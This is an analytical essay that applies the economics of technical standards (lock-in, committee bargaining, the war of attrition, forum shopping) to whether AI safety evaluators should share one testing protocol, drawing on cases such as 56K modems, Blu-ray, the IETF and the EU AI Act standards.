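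The economist Margolis, a critic of much of this literature, argues that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects in this way. This seems more plausible for a handful of AI developers than for millions of people buying video players. But a contract between developers would reflect only their own interests, and regulators and the public may care more about comparable results than the developers do.

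### Tipping, lock-in and inertia

With more adopters, the order in which they choose also matters. A market *tips* when one option gets so far ahead that newcomers choose it even if they would otherwise prefer something else. This leads to *lock-in*, where the lead is too large for ordinary incentives to reverse. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best.

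*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) explains how adopters can settle on one technology. Two equally common types of adopter arrive in random order. One type prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. At first everyone picks their favourite, so the gap in adoption between A and B grows and shrinks at random. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who prefer the other choose the leader, and from then on its lead can only grow.

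Suppose that people who prefer B choose A anyway once A leads by 3 adoptions, while people who prefer A choose B only once B leads by 5. A then wins with probability 5/(3 + 5), or 62.5%, and everyone starts choosing the same protocol after an average of 3 × 5 = 15 adoptions. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can calculate these odds but can't predict the winner.

Frontier AI has so few developers that it may never get that far. With only twelve adopters, the number of companies in METR's comparison of safety policies, there is about a 47% chance in this example that neither side gets the lead it needs. Arthur also finds that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity level off. The benefit of comparability probably does, since a test that already has results for the ten leading models gains little from an eleventh.

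Economists disagree about how often lock-in leads to a bad result. One of Arthur's examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop early typewriter keys from jamming. Typists learned it, teachers taught it, and it outlasted the mechanical problem. Farrell and Simcoe note that other economists, including Margolis, dispute the evidence on QWERTY and expect markets to choose the best available technology if the benefits of switching exceed the costs. Farrell and Simcoe add that natural experiments that could resolve the debate are hard to find.

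Users may also keep an old standard when they would be better off if they all switched, a problem called *excess inertia*. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that this can happen when people can only switch gradually, because the first to switch suffer disproportionately from being incompatible with everyone else. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that uncertainty can have a similar effect. Each firm would join a move to the new standard, but none is confident enough that the others would follow to start it. The opposite mistake, *excess momentum*, is also possible, because people who switch don't consider the harm to those still using the old standard.

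The first evaluator to adopt a better protocol can no longer compare its new results with other evaluators' results or with its own earlier ones. This is why AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track cyber capability over time.

### 56K modems

In 1997, two incompatible kinds of modem went on sale, both able to receive data at up to 56 kilobits per second over an ordinary telephone line. US Robotics sold x2, and Rockwell and Lucent backed K56flex. Customers got the higher speed only if their internet service provider (ISP) had equipment of the same kind, so one might expect an ISP to choose whichever kind looked likely to win.

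Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, studied which modem technologies ISPs chose. People wanted to reach their ISP with a local call, so each ISP competed mainly with others in its area. This gave the economists many small markets to compare rather than one national one. They found that ISPs were less likely to adopt a technology if more of their competitors had adopted it.

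This result is more convincing because the most obvious source of error would bias it in the opposite direction. ISPs in the same area have similar telephone lines and customers, so they should tend to make similar choices even if they ignore each other. It is hard to explain why they tended to choose differently unless they did so on purpose.

ISPs had a good commercial reason to choose different modems from their competitors. Two ISPs with the same modems offered almost the same service and had to compete on price, but an ISP with the other kind could attract customers that its neighbour couldn't serve at full speed. In the two-developer game, this means competition raised the payoff from a split.

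The split also gave customers a reason to put off buying a modem. If ISPs keep avoiding each other's choice, a small early lead is weak evidence of which technology will win. While customers wait, an ISP gains less from choosing the winning technology. Farrell and Simcoe cite the modem study as evidence that the conflict delayed consumer adoption.

In 1998 the ITU agreed on a common standard, V.90, that combined elements of both technologies. *Coordination costs and standard setting*, a separate analysis of the case, argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here. It examines how the market and the ITU negotiations influenced each other. V.90 shows that a split can end in agreement even when adopters are diverging, although in this case agreement required negotiation outside the market.

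### Blu-ray and HD DVD

The contest between two high-definition video disc formats ended very differently. Sony and its allies backed Blu-ray, while Toshiba led the group behind the incompatible HD DVD. According to *Pushing technological progress by strategic manouevring*, a study of the contest, HD DVD reached the market first and had cheaper products.

Blu-ray and HD DVD were evenly matched through 2007, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tech roundup*. On 4 January 2008 Warner Bros. announced that it would release films only on Blu-ray, which gave that format about 70% of the high-definition market. In February, Netflix said it would stop renting out HD DVDs, and Wal-Mart, the largest US retailer, said it would stop selling them. Toshiba gave up on 19 February. AP's *HD-DVD done, Blu-ray wins* (2008) quotes its president as saying that after Warner's decision "we simply had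 no chance to win". About a million people had already bought HD DVD machines.

Consumers had little influence on the outcome. Many held off buying a player because they didn't know which format would survive, much as modem buyers had waited a decade earlier. *Pushing technological progress by strategic manouevring* concludes that the contest depended on support from companies throughout the supply chain and on how people adopt video game consoles. Sony had sold 10.5 million PlayStation 3 consoles, all of which could play Blu-ray discs. Microsoft supported HD DVD but sold the drive for its Xbox 360 separately, and only about 300,000 people had the drive.

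Studios converged on one disc format, while ISPs split over which modem to use. A likely reason is that films already differ from one another. A studio didn't need an unusual disc format to stand out, and releasing films in the less popular format cost it sales. ISPs sold nearly identical services, so their choice of modem was one of the few ways they could distinguish themselves.

Two cases can't show how common either outcome is, and other contests have ended differently. Farrell and Simcoe describe a stalemate in mobile telephones, where two technologies each kept a significant share of the world market. They also point to standards that turned out to serve different purposes. Bluetooth's designers intended it for home networks, but it lost that market to Wi-Fi and became common in headsets and keyboards.

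### What carries over to safety tests

Unlike a modem or a disc, a safety test doesn't have to work with other equipment. Two AI models work equally well whether or not their developers use the same test. A shared protocol avoids repeated testing and makes results comparable, but these benefits are smaller than those of compatibility.

Using one protocol can save a lot of compute and staff time. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use up to a billion tokens, and somebody still has to read the transcripts. But when two protocols are in use, a developer can run both. Farrell and Simcoe call adopting several incompatible systems at once *multi-homing*. OpenAI did something similar in its cyber testing of GPT-6 Astra. For a large developer, the cost of another set of tests is probably minor, although staff time may be scarce in the weeks before a release. The cost would matter more to a small developer.

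This suggests that a split causes fewer problems in AI evaluation than in consumer electronics, and that adopters are less likely to settle on a single evaluation protocol.

Public benchmarks are a partial exception, because people use them to rank models and a ranking is more useful when it includes more models. That may be why ExploitBench spread so quickly. By contrast, a developer gains little by adopting a competitor's threshold for "dangerous" unless a regulator or a large customer asks for it.

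The choice also depends on who is making it. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, distinguish competition to establish a standard from competition within a common one, and note that firms in the same industry may prefer different forms. Developers compete mostly on their models, so many of them could probably accept a common test. Independent evaluators are more like the ISPs. If five of them run the same public benchmark, they have little to compete on except price and reputation, while an evaluator with good private tasks can offer something developers can't get elsewhere. The analogy is imperfect because evaluators also have a scientific reason to keep tasks private.

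### The case for several protocols

A test becomes less informative when developers know that it is the one that counts. This can happen without any cheating. Suppose a developer has ten equally dangerous versions of a model, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer releases the version with the lowest danger score, that score will be about 4.6 points too low on average. Training on similar questions would add to the problem. A second test with independent errors would not have this selection bias, as long as the developer didn't also use it to choose the version.

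When two options get worse with use, Arthur's model instead predicts that adopters will move towards whichever is behind, so both survive. Hydroelectric power is one of his examples of such an option, because it becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. Secret test items may also get worse with use, since each additional developer who runs them increases the chance of a leak. If this effect outweighs the gain from comparability, several tests could persist without anyone planning it.

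Using several protocols also makes it less likely that everyone will miss the same danger. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability because of a flaw in its design. If it does miss the capability, a second institute that runs the same test will miss it too. Two independent tests, each with a 20% chance of missing it, would both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Real tests are rarely independent, because their designers read the same papers and use the same software. If half of each test's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as tasks that are too short, the chance that both miss is about 11%. This is still much lower than the 20% for a single test, but using two tests also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and these errors are independent, nearly 10% of safe models will fail at least one test.

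Choosing a single protocol early also risks locking in a method that soon stops working. Arthur thinks lock-in most often begins with a sensible choice that users can't easily leave once conditions change, citing the programming language FORTRAN. The token limit could easily have become another example. After the July 2025 joint exercise, a committee could reasonably have written a limit of 2.5 million tokens into a standard, and it would soon have been far too low for the best models.

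A common protocol could avoid some of these problems if evaluators agreed on how to count attempts, set token limits, validate judges and report results, but each kept its own secret tasks. Developers would then find it harder to train for a particular set of questions, and a mistake in one task would affect only one evaluator's results.

But a common method can lead every evaluator to make the same mistake. If it gives models too few tools, for example, every evaluator will underestimate what the models can do, however varied the tasks are. A common method would also not be enough to make scores comparable, because different tasks vary in difficulty, as the two sets of cyber tasks in the July 2025 exercise did.

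On balance, the case for a single approach is strongest for reporting and basic statistics, where variety adds little, and weakest for tasks. Elicitation falls in between, because evaluators need to know how much effort others made, but it is useful if some try unusual ways to get more out of a model.

### Crosswalks, common formats and mutual recognition

Organisations that keep separate protocols can still make their results more useful to each other. Farrell and Simcoe list converters, which make different systems partly compatible, among the main alternatives to a single standard. For evaluations, the nearest equivalent is a *crosswalk*, a table that matches parts of one protocol with parts of another.

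The simplest crosswalks are tables that match the requirements of one protocol to those of another. If both protocols require evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on, a developer who has done this for one can see that it doesn't need to repeat it for the other. The table also shows which requirements have no counterpart, but not whether similarly worded requirements are equally strict.

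A crosswalk between scores takes more work. Evaluators run several reference models under both protocols, then fit a conversion to the results. Suppose three models score 10%, 40% and 70% on test A and 20%, 50% and 80% on test B. A new model that scores 55% on A would probably score about 65% on B.

Converting scores from test A to test B works only if the two tests measure nearly the same thing. One model might score 40% on A and 50% on B, while another scores 45% on A but 35% on B because it is good at the skills that A emphasises. No sensible conversion can fit both models. The conversion is also least reliable for models that score above all the reference models, as new frontier models often do, so evaluators would have to keep updating it.

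**Common reporting formats** standardise how people describe test results, but not the tests themselves. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose an "AI nutrition label", a machine-readable file with information about an AI system's bias, energy use and training data. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a standard list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement through a US executive order and government purchasing rules, without a treaty.

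Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed label doesn't set legal thresholds. Developers would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, but they would choose the measures and explain their choice, because there is no universally correct definition of fairness. Two developers could therefore fill in every field correctly and still report numbers that can't be compared.

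A format for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities would be more useful if it included the outcome and token count of every attempt at every task. With ten recorded attempts per task, readers could calculate the average success rate or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They could also estimate the score under a lower token limit by ignoring successes that used more tokens than that, although a model that knows its limit may work differently. They couldn't estimate the score under a higher limit this way, because records of attempts stopped at 2.5 million tokens don't show what the model would have done with 100 million. This is a good reason to run at least some tests with generous limits.

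Under mutual recognition, two bodies accept each other's results without converting scores. They have to agree on which tests are covered, who is competent to run them, what a report must contain, and when either body may test again. They also have to decide whether to accept only the measurements or the verdict as well. A body with a stricter threshold can reuse another's measurements, but it must understand the other body's scale to reach its own verdict.

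Mutual recognition, where each standards body accepts the other's verdict, saves developers from repeated testing but removes the second chance to catch a mistake. If two independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability, a model with that capability will pass both 4% of the time. If the developer has to take only one test, this rises to 20%. Retesting a random quarter of models under the second protocol would lower it to 16%.

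The outcome is worse if a developer can take both tests privately and submit only the better result. A dangerous model would then pass whenever either test missed the capability, which happens 36% of the time. Bodies that recognise each other's results can prevent much of this by requiring developers to disclose every test they take, including those they fail.

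## How committees reach agreement or stall

When organisations want a single protocol but disagree about which to adopt, they can try to settle it in a committee, as the rival modem makers eventually did at the ITU. Most standards committees decide by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A few determined members can therefore hold up a decision for a long time. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) notes that the IEC reported a mean development time of 87 months in 1991. By 1999 the IEC reported that a fifth of its standards had taken less than three years.

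### Committee, market or both

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared three ways to choose between incompatible standards. In a committee, the firms talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't talk, and they end up with the same standard only if one commits first and the others follow. In a mix of the two, they negotiate, but any firm can still commit unilaterally. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee is slower than the market but more likely to achieve coordination, and that it does better overall even when speed matters.

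The two-developer game described earlier helps explain why. Each developer gets 3 if both use its favourite protocol, 2 if both use the other's favourite, and 1 if each uses its own. Suppose they never talk. In each round, a developer either commits to its favourite for good or waits. If one commits, the other follows. If both commit at once, the split is permanent. If neither commits, they play another round.

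When waiting has almost no downside, there is an equilibrium in which each developer commits with a probability of one half. Committing is worth 3 if the other developer waits and 1 if both commit, an average of 2. Waiting is worth 2 if the other developer commits and otherwise leads to another round, which is also worth 2. In each round, there is a one-quarter chance that both commit, which ends the contest in a split, and a one-half chance that only one does, which ends it in agreement. A third of these contests therefore end in a split.

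In a committee, neither developer can commit, so they can't split by accident. Each insists on its own protocol until one yields, and the delay can use up much of the benefit of agreeing. A developer that is undecided between holding out and yielding must expect the same value from both. Yielding is worth 2, so the committee is worth 2 to each developer, the same as the market.

The tie breaks in the committee's favour when delay reduces payoffs. If payoffs lose 10% of their value with each round of delay, the market is worth only about 1.86 to each developer, because a developer willing to follow must still wait for the other to lead. In a committee, it can yield immediately and receive a payoff of 2.

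Farrell and Saloner found that committees work better when firms can also act unilaterally. A firm that is tired of arguing can end the deadlock by adopting its own protocol, and because the firms are also negotiating, they are less likely to commit to different protocols at the same time. The more important coordination is relative to the conflict between firms, the more closely this mix of negotiation and unilateral action resembles a pure committee. In their survey of routes to compatibility, Farrell and Simcoe see similar logic in the informal motto of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), "rough consensus and running code". Under this motto, engineers should try things out before the committee has resolved every issue, but they should roughly agree before everyone builds on the result.

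AI evaluators already reach agreement partly by adopting each other's tests. Other institutes took up CAISI's version of Cybench without anyone first having to persuade a committee.

Delaney and Driouchi (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, dispute that committees are better than markets in general. In their model, the payoff from a standard is uncertain and changes over time, so waiting has some value. A firm should negotiate while it expects to gain more from following than from leading, and commit unilaterally once leading is at least as good. They find that a firm's expected payoff in the committee equals its payoff at the point where it would be ready to lead, so neither mechanism is better. They also find that markets are most likely to split when both firms have a lot to gain from moving first.

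Which model fits AI evaluation better depends on whether commitments are irrevocable. A developer that has adopted one test can add another later at moderate cost, so a unilateral move is less risky than in either model, but also less likely to make others follow.

### The war of attrition

Economists call the committee's waiting game a *war of attrition*. Two sponsors each have a proposal. Both prefer either proposal to no standard, but each gains more if its own wins. They can't find a compromise, and neither can pay the other to give way, so they can only hold out. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because of antitrust law and partly because firms might submit weak proposals just to be bought off.

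In the simplest version, each sponsor knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose. Winning is worth *D* more than yielding, and each month without an agreement costs each sponsor *c*. Consider a sponsor that could yield now or wait a short time *dt*. Waiting costs *c* × *dt*. If the rival yields at a rate of *h* per month, there is a probability of *h* × *dt* that it gives up in that time, which would be worth *D*. The sponsor is indifferent between yielding and waiting when the cost equals the expected gain:

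*c* × *dt* = *h* × *dt* × *D*, so *h* = *c*/*D*

If the rival yielded at a faster rate, the sponsor would always prefer to wait, and if it yielded at a slower rate, the sponsor would give up at once. In the symmetric equilibrium, both therefore yield at random at a rate of *c*/*D*. The contest ends as soon as either of them does, so it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*D*, and the expected delay is

1 ÷ (2*c*/*D*) = *D*/(2*c*)

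With *D* = 12 and *c* = 1, the sponsors take an average of six months to agree. Halving *D* to 6 cuts the average delay to three months.

Individual contests can be much shorter or longer than the average. With *D* = 12 and *c* = 1, there is a 37% chance that the sponsors are still arguing after six months and a 14% chance after a year. Sponsors still arguing after a year can expect another six months of deadlock, because agreement in the model doesn't become more likely as time passes.

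The sponsors also lose 12 between them over six months of delay, as much as the winner gains. If they had tossed a coin on the first day, each would have been 6 better off on average. Raising the monthly loss to 2 each would shorten the average delay to three months, but they would still lose 12 in total. A smaller *D* would reduce that total, for example if the winning protocol were easy for the loser to adopt.

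For frontier AI, *c* may be very small. Developers can release models without an agreed protocol, so they lose little beyond staff time from another month of talks. If *c* is 0.25 and *D* is still 12, the expected delay is two years. The sponsors are no worse off, because they still lose 12 in total, but regulators and the public wait four times as long for comparable results. A law that requires developers to use an agreed protocol could raise *c*.

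Some participants may benefit from delay. In early 1988 AT&T, which owned the Unix operating system, agreed to develop it further with Sun Microsystems. Competitors feared the two companies would gain an unfair lead. In May, IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and four others announced the Open Software Foundation to develop an alternative, and in October AT&T's supporters formed a group of their own. *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988) gives two reasons why the camps failed to compromise. Large vendors profited from customers locked in to the vendors' own systems, so they gained from the disagreement and had a reason to insist on terms the other side might reject. Computer users stood to benefit most from a common standard but took no part in the negotiations.

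If a sponsor gains from delay, its *c* is negative, the formula no longer applies, and the sponsor has no reason ever to yield. An AI developer that would rather have no agreed threshold for dangerous capabilities could take part in a committee in good standing and still not want it to finish.

The simple version also predicts the winner poorly. Suppose that winning is worth 24 to one sponsor and 12 to the other, and that *c* is 1 for both. Each sponsor has to yield at a rate that keeps its rival indifferent, which is 1/12 a month for the sponsor with more at stake and 1/24 for the other. The sponsor with twice as much to gain therefore wins only a third of the time, which is hard to believe. When one sponsor is dominant, another equilibrium seems more realistic, in which everyone expects that sponsor never to yield, so the other gives up immediately. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may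 once have had this position in computing, and AT&T in US telecommunications.

### Why waiting can select the better proposal

In the simple version, delay achieves nothing because both sponsors already know everything about the two proposals. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) gives the sponsors private information and studies the trade-off between speed and quality. Farrell and Simcoe later developed this approach in a model where each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. If a proposal of quality *q* becomes the standard, its sponsor gets *W* × *q* and the other sponsor gets *L* × *q*, where *W* is larger than *L*.

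A sponsor's payoff depends on the quality of its own proposal if it holds out and wins, and on the quality of its rival's if it yields. A sponsor with a good proposal therefore has more to gain from holding out and will wait longer. The sponsor with the worse proposal yields first, so the better proposal wins.

How long this takes depends on *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, a measure of the sponsors' vested interest. If *v* is 0.2, a sponsor gets 20% more when a proposal of a given quality is its own. If all qualities between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the sponsors discount the future at a rate *r*, Farrell and Simcoe's general solution simplifies. A sponsor with quality *q* will hold out for

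*t*(*q*) = −(*v*/*r*) × ln(1 − *q*²)

With *v* = 0.2 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a sponsor whose proposal has a quality of 0.2 yields after a month. At 0.5 the sponsor holds out for seven months, and at 0.9 for more than three years. The contest ends when the sponsor with the worse proposal yields, so delays are longest when both proposals are excellent, even though the choice between them matters least then. Halving *v* halves all these times, and the delay approaches zero as *v* does.

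In the simple version, the sponsors always do better with a coin toss, but that isn't always true when quality is private. With *v* = 0.2, the war of attrition is worth about 26% more to them than an immediate coin toss, because it selects the better proposal and usually doesn't take too long. Delays get worse as vested interest grows, and in this example the coin toss becomes better once the winner gets more than about 2.4 times as much as the loser.

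Farrell and Simcoe also show that a neutral participant can improve on both methods without knowing anything about the proposals' quality. The participant lets the sponsors argue for a while, in case one with a poor proposal gives up, and picks a proposal at random if nobody does. The sponsors might well agree to this before they know how good their proposals are, but once they know, a sponsor with a strong proposal would rather keep arguing.

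The encouraging result about quality depends on the assumption that only quality makes a sponsor willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that other things could matter too. Small firms, for example, often want a standard more than large ones do, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals. In AI evaluation, a large developer with its own rulebook can continue without a shared protocol almost indefinitely, while a small evaluator may need one to attract customers. If the developer's proposal won after two years of argument, that would be weak evidence that it was the better test.

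### Commercial interests at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best evidence on how vested interests affect delay comes from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its early members were mostly academics and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied whether this shift slowed the IETF's committees, called working groups.

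In Simcoe's theory, unlike in the war of attrition, proposals can improve over time. Some delay is therefore useful because it may produce a better standard. Members can also make concessions, such as technical compromises or generous licences. Talks last too long only if members want their own technology to win and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers.

Simcoe analysed 2,601 proposals that were revised at least once, out of 3,521 submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003, and measured the time from each proposal's first submission to its final revision. Simcoe measured commercial interest with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on the working group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before the proposal.

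Groups with more company employees might also work on harder problems, so a simple correlation between the ratio and delay would prove little. Simcoe therefore compared standards with other IETF documents that describe useful ideas without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. Difficult technology or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document, while commercial conflict should mainly delay standards.

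Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, relative to the comparison group. Participation rose 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an additional 234 days, or about eight months. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were innovating most. It was small or absent for standards on the basic routing of data, where the main standards were already in place.

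Standards with academic or non-profit authors took a further three to six months. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade. A company with interests in many committees can give way in one and ask for something in another, but a university researcher with a single proposal can't. Independent evaluators and academics in AI committees may have the same problem.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Comparing documents within the same working group reduces the estimate to 5.4 days per point. Correcting for the possibility that authors moved controversial proposals off the standards track raises it to 12.3. Restricting the model to standards gives 4.2. For a 30-point rise, these estimates imply a delay of between four months and a year.

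The study has other limitations. An email address shows where someone works but not whether they are obstructing a standard, and the share of companies in a group may partly reflect how important the technology is. A second measure of conflict, based on authors' patents, had no clear effect in the main comparison. The main estimates also leave out the roughly 40% of proposals that had not become published documents. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) estimates that 60% of IETF proposals contain a publishable idea but that only a third of those ideas survive the review process. A study of how long successful standards take misses the loss of good proposals that authors abandon.

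The IETF study is still the most convincing test of the theory, mainly because of its comparison group, but its result applies less clearly to AI evaluation. A safety protocol rarely decides whose product sells, as an IETF standard can. This suggests a smaller *D*, but waiting probably does less harm too.

### The timetable for European and international AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in healthcare, education and hiring. Providers must show, for example, that a system is accurate, robust and secure. The Act leaves the technical details to European standards, and CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, is writing most of them. These standards mainly concern high-risk systems, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but they show how quickly a formal committee can work on AI testing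 when a government is waiting for the result.

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025, which the committee missed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to make the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. At the end of October 2025, the first of the standards, a draft on quality management, went out to national standards bodies for comment and a vote. Even on the revised timetable, the work would take about three and a half years from the request instead of two.

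ISO and IEC have also made slow progress on testing. They published a technical report on the robustness of neural networks in 2021 and a standard on mathematical methods for assessing it in 2023. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2021 report as highly generic and notes that a third part, which should include tests and metrics, was still under development. In 2025 ISO and IEC published an overview of AI testing, part 2 of their 42119 series, as a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. A part on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, was still in draft.

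### Rival explanations for the delay

A war of attrition is one possible explanation for JTC 21's delay. Companies that already have their own testing procedures would rather see those in the standard than pay to change them. But the missed deadline alone is poor evidence of this, because the deadline was ambitious. It allowed two years, slightly less than the IETF took for an average standard, and an IETF standard usually covers a single technical protocol. JTC 21 had to write several standards that apply to systems as different as medical software and exam grading.

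The science is also immature, so a committee whose members agree completely about commercial interests might still not know what to write in a standard. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the AI Act itself acknowledges a lack of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Researchers use "robustness" for several things, including resistance to deliberate attacks and stable performance when conditions change. Which of these matters depends on the system. A self-driving car has to withstand attempts to fool its cameras, but an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not need such protection.

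Tamponi and colleagues also blame the attempt to write general standards for all kinds of AI. They propose shared principles and terms, separate standards for particular uses, and a repository of tests that providers can update. This would probably help with the scientific problem, but the same experts would have more documents to write.

A shortage of experts is a third plausible cause. Few people understand both AI testing and the drafting of standards, and several organisations want their time. Participation is also expensive. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium-sized or large company that uses standards spends about $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins. Companies with a strong interest in the result can justify this cost more easily than universities or charities, so a shortage of experts may also increase the share of members with interests to defend. As part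 of the October 2025 measures, CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experienced drafters. Small groups are a sensible response to a lack of drafting capacity, but they can also make it easier to get past a dispute, so their use doesn't show which problem caused the delays.

These explanations are hard to separate because, under both, committees should finish terminology and management procedures before test methods and pass marks. Commercial conflict would delay test methods and pass marks because companies have more to lose there, and immature science would delay them because they are the hardest part scientifically. A general overview of testing was published before a document on red teaming, which fits both explanations.

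Simcoe's method suggests a better test, which is to compare how long ISO and IEC take to produce standards and technical reports on the same AI subject. Technical reports contain no requirements that a company has to meet. If the science or a lack of experts is the main problem, both should be slow. If vested interest is the main problem, standards should be much slower, especially in working groups with many company members. The comparison would need to allow for the extra care it takes to draft requirements. It would also help to know whether the late drafts had two complete, competing proposals, as in a war of attrition, or just unfinished sections.

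Immature science and an optimistic deadline probably explain more of JTC 21's delay than a war of attrition does. The evidence that methods are missing is direct, while the evidence for commercial conflict comes mostly from other industries. Commercial conflict could matter more as the methods improve. Once there are two or three good ways to test for something, companies will have invested in different ones and will argue about which to choose. In their survey, Farrell and Simcoe mention starting before firms commit to different designs as one way to avoid deadlock. This is hard in AI testing, because a committee that starts before companies have vested interests may also start before anyone knows which tests work.

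Committees can also avoid deadlock by agreeing on a partial standard and leaving the contested parts open. NAAIMES did something like this with its guidance on automated evaluations, and its members could finish within months partly because nobody had to give up a preferred method.

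## How developers choose among standards bodies

A company can often choose where to take its proposal, unlike in a war of attrition, where rivals have to settle their dispute in one committee. It might go to a formal body with demanding procedures, join a small industry group that is likely to agree, or start its own organisation. *Forum shopping* means choosing the standards body or certifier most likely to give the result one wants.

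Companies often choose a standards body that isn't the most lenient. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) shows why. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve a proposal, but people are more likely to adopt one it has approved. Authors and companies issuing securities face the same trade-off, and so might a developer who wants outsiders to believe that its AI model is safe.

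### How strict a body a sponsor needs

A sponsor has a proposal, such as a technical standard, and wants people to use it. In the simple version of the model that Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out, each user who adopts the proposal gains

*a* + *b* + *c*

The first term, *a*, is the appeal that everybody can see, including how the proposal compares with its rivals. The second, *b*, is hidden quality, which neither the users nor the sponsor knows. The third, *c*, is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes to users, such as free licences. A user who doesn't adopt the proposal gets a payoff of zero.

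The sponsor first chooses a body and a level of concessions. The body then studies the proposal, learns *b*, and endorses the proposal if

*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0

where *π* is the sponsor's profit if people adopt the proposal and *α* is the weight that the body gives to that profit. A body with an *α* of 0 cares only about users, while one with an *α* of 1 cares equally about both sides. Finally, the users decide. They know *α* but not *b*, so all they learn from an endorsement is that *b* is above the body's cutoff. The friendlier the body is to sponsors, the lower its cutoff and the less its endorsement is worth.

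Suppose that *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the sponsor makes no concessions, and its profit is 0.5. A body then endorses the proposal if *b* is at least −*a* − 0.5*α*. The average *b* among endorsed proposals is halfway between this cutoff and 1. Users adopt if *a* plus that average is at least zero, which simplifies to

*α* ≤ 2(1 + *a*)

The sponsor wants the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade users, so a sponsor with a weaker proposal has to choose a stricter body. An endorsement persuades users only if *α* is at most 1.6 when *a* is −0.2, and at most 1.2 when *a* is −0.4. At those limits, the stronger proposal has an 80% chance of endorsement and the weaker one has a 60% chance. The sponsor of the weaker proposal could raise its chance to 70% by going to the body with an *α* of 1.6, but users would then expect to lose 0.1 by adopting, so the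 endorsement would not persuade them.

Concessions are another way to persuade users. Suppose that a concession of *c* reduces the sponsor's profit to 0.5 − 2*c*², so small concessions cost little and large ones cost a lot. The best choices are then approximately:

| | Stronger proposal (*a* = −0.2) | Weaker proposal (*a* = −0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No concessions:** highest *α* that users accept | 1.6 | 1.2 |
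| Chance of endorsement | 80% | 60% |
| **Best concession** | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Highest *α* that users accept | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| Chance of endorsement | 93% | 75% |

Both sponsors gain by making concessions because they can then use a friendlier standards body. But the sponsor with the weaker proposal concedes more and still needs the stricter body. This is Lerner and Tirole's main result, and it applies well beyond this example.

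The result changes slightly if the sponsor can charge users a royalty. It can then collect more when users benefit more, so it has a reason to care about their welfare. Its best choice is a body with an *α* of exactly 1. The sponsor only wants a body that leans towards users if the proposal is so unattractive that the royalty has fallen to zero.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, standards bodies with different levels of strictness can coexist because each suits a different kind of proposal, but the bodies needn't endorse incompatible protocols. Lerner and Tirole also extend the model to sponsors of competing standards, who have to consider which bodies their rivals will choose.

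### Evidence from nearly 60 standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They found the bodies by following one published list to others until new lists added few new names. They then read charters and bylaws, sent a survey and interviewed people in the organisations.

They couldn't measure *α* directly, so they gave each body one point for each of four features that suggest friendliness to sponsors:

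- it is a special interest group, usually a narrow set of companies that also markets its standards
- all its members are corporations
- it approves standards by majority vote, without requiring consensus or a super-majority
- it was founded after 1995, the median year in the sample.

A second score, from zero to two, measured the concessions each body required. It covered whether sponsors had to license their patents, either free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and whether they had to bring disputes to the body's own adjudicator.

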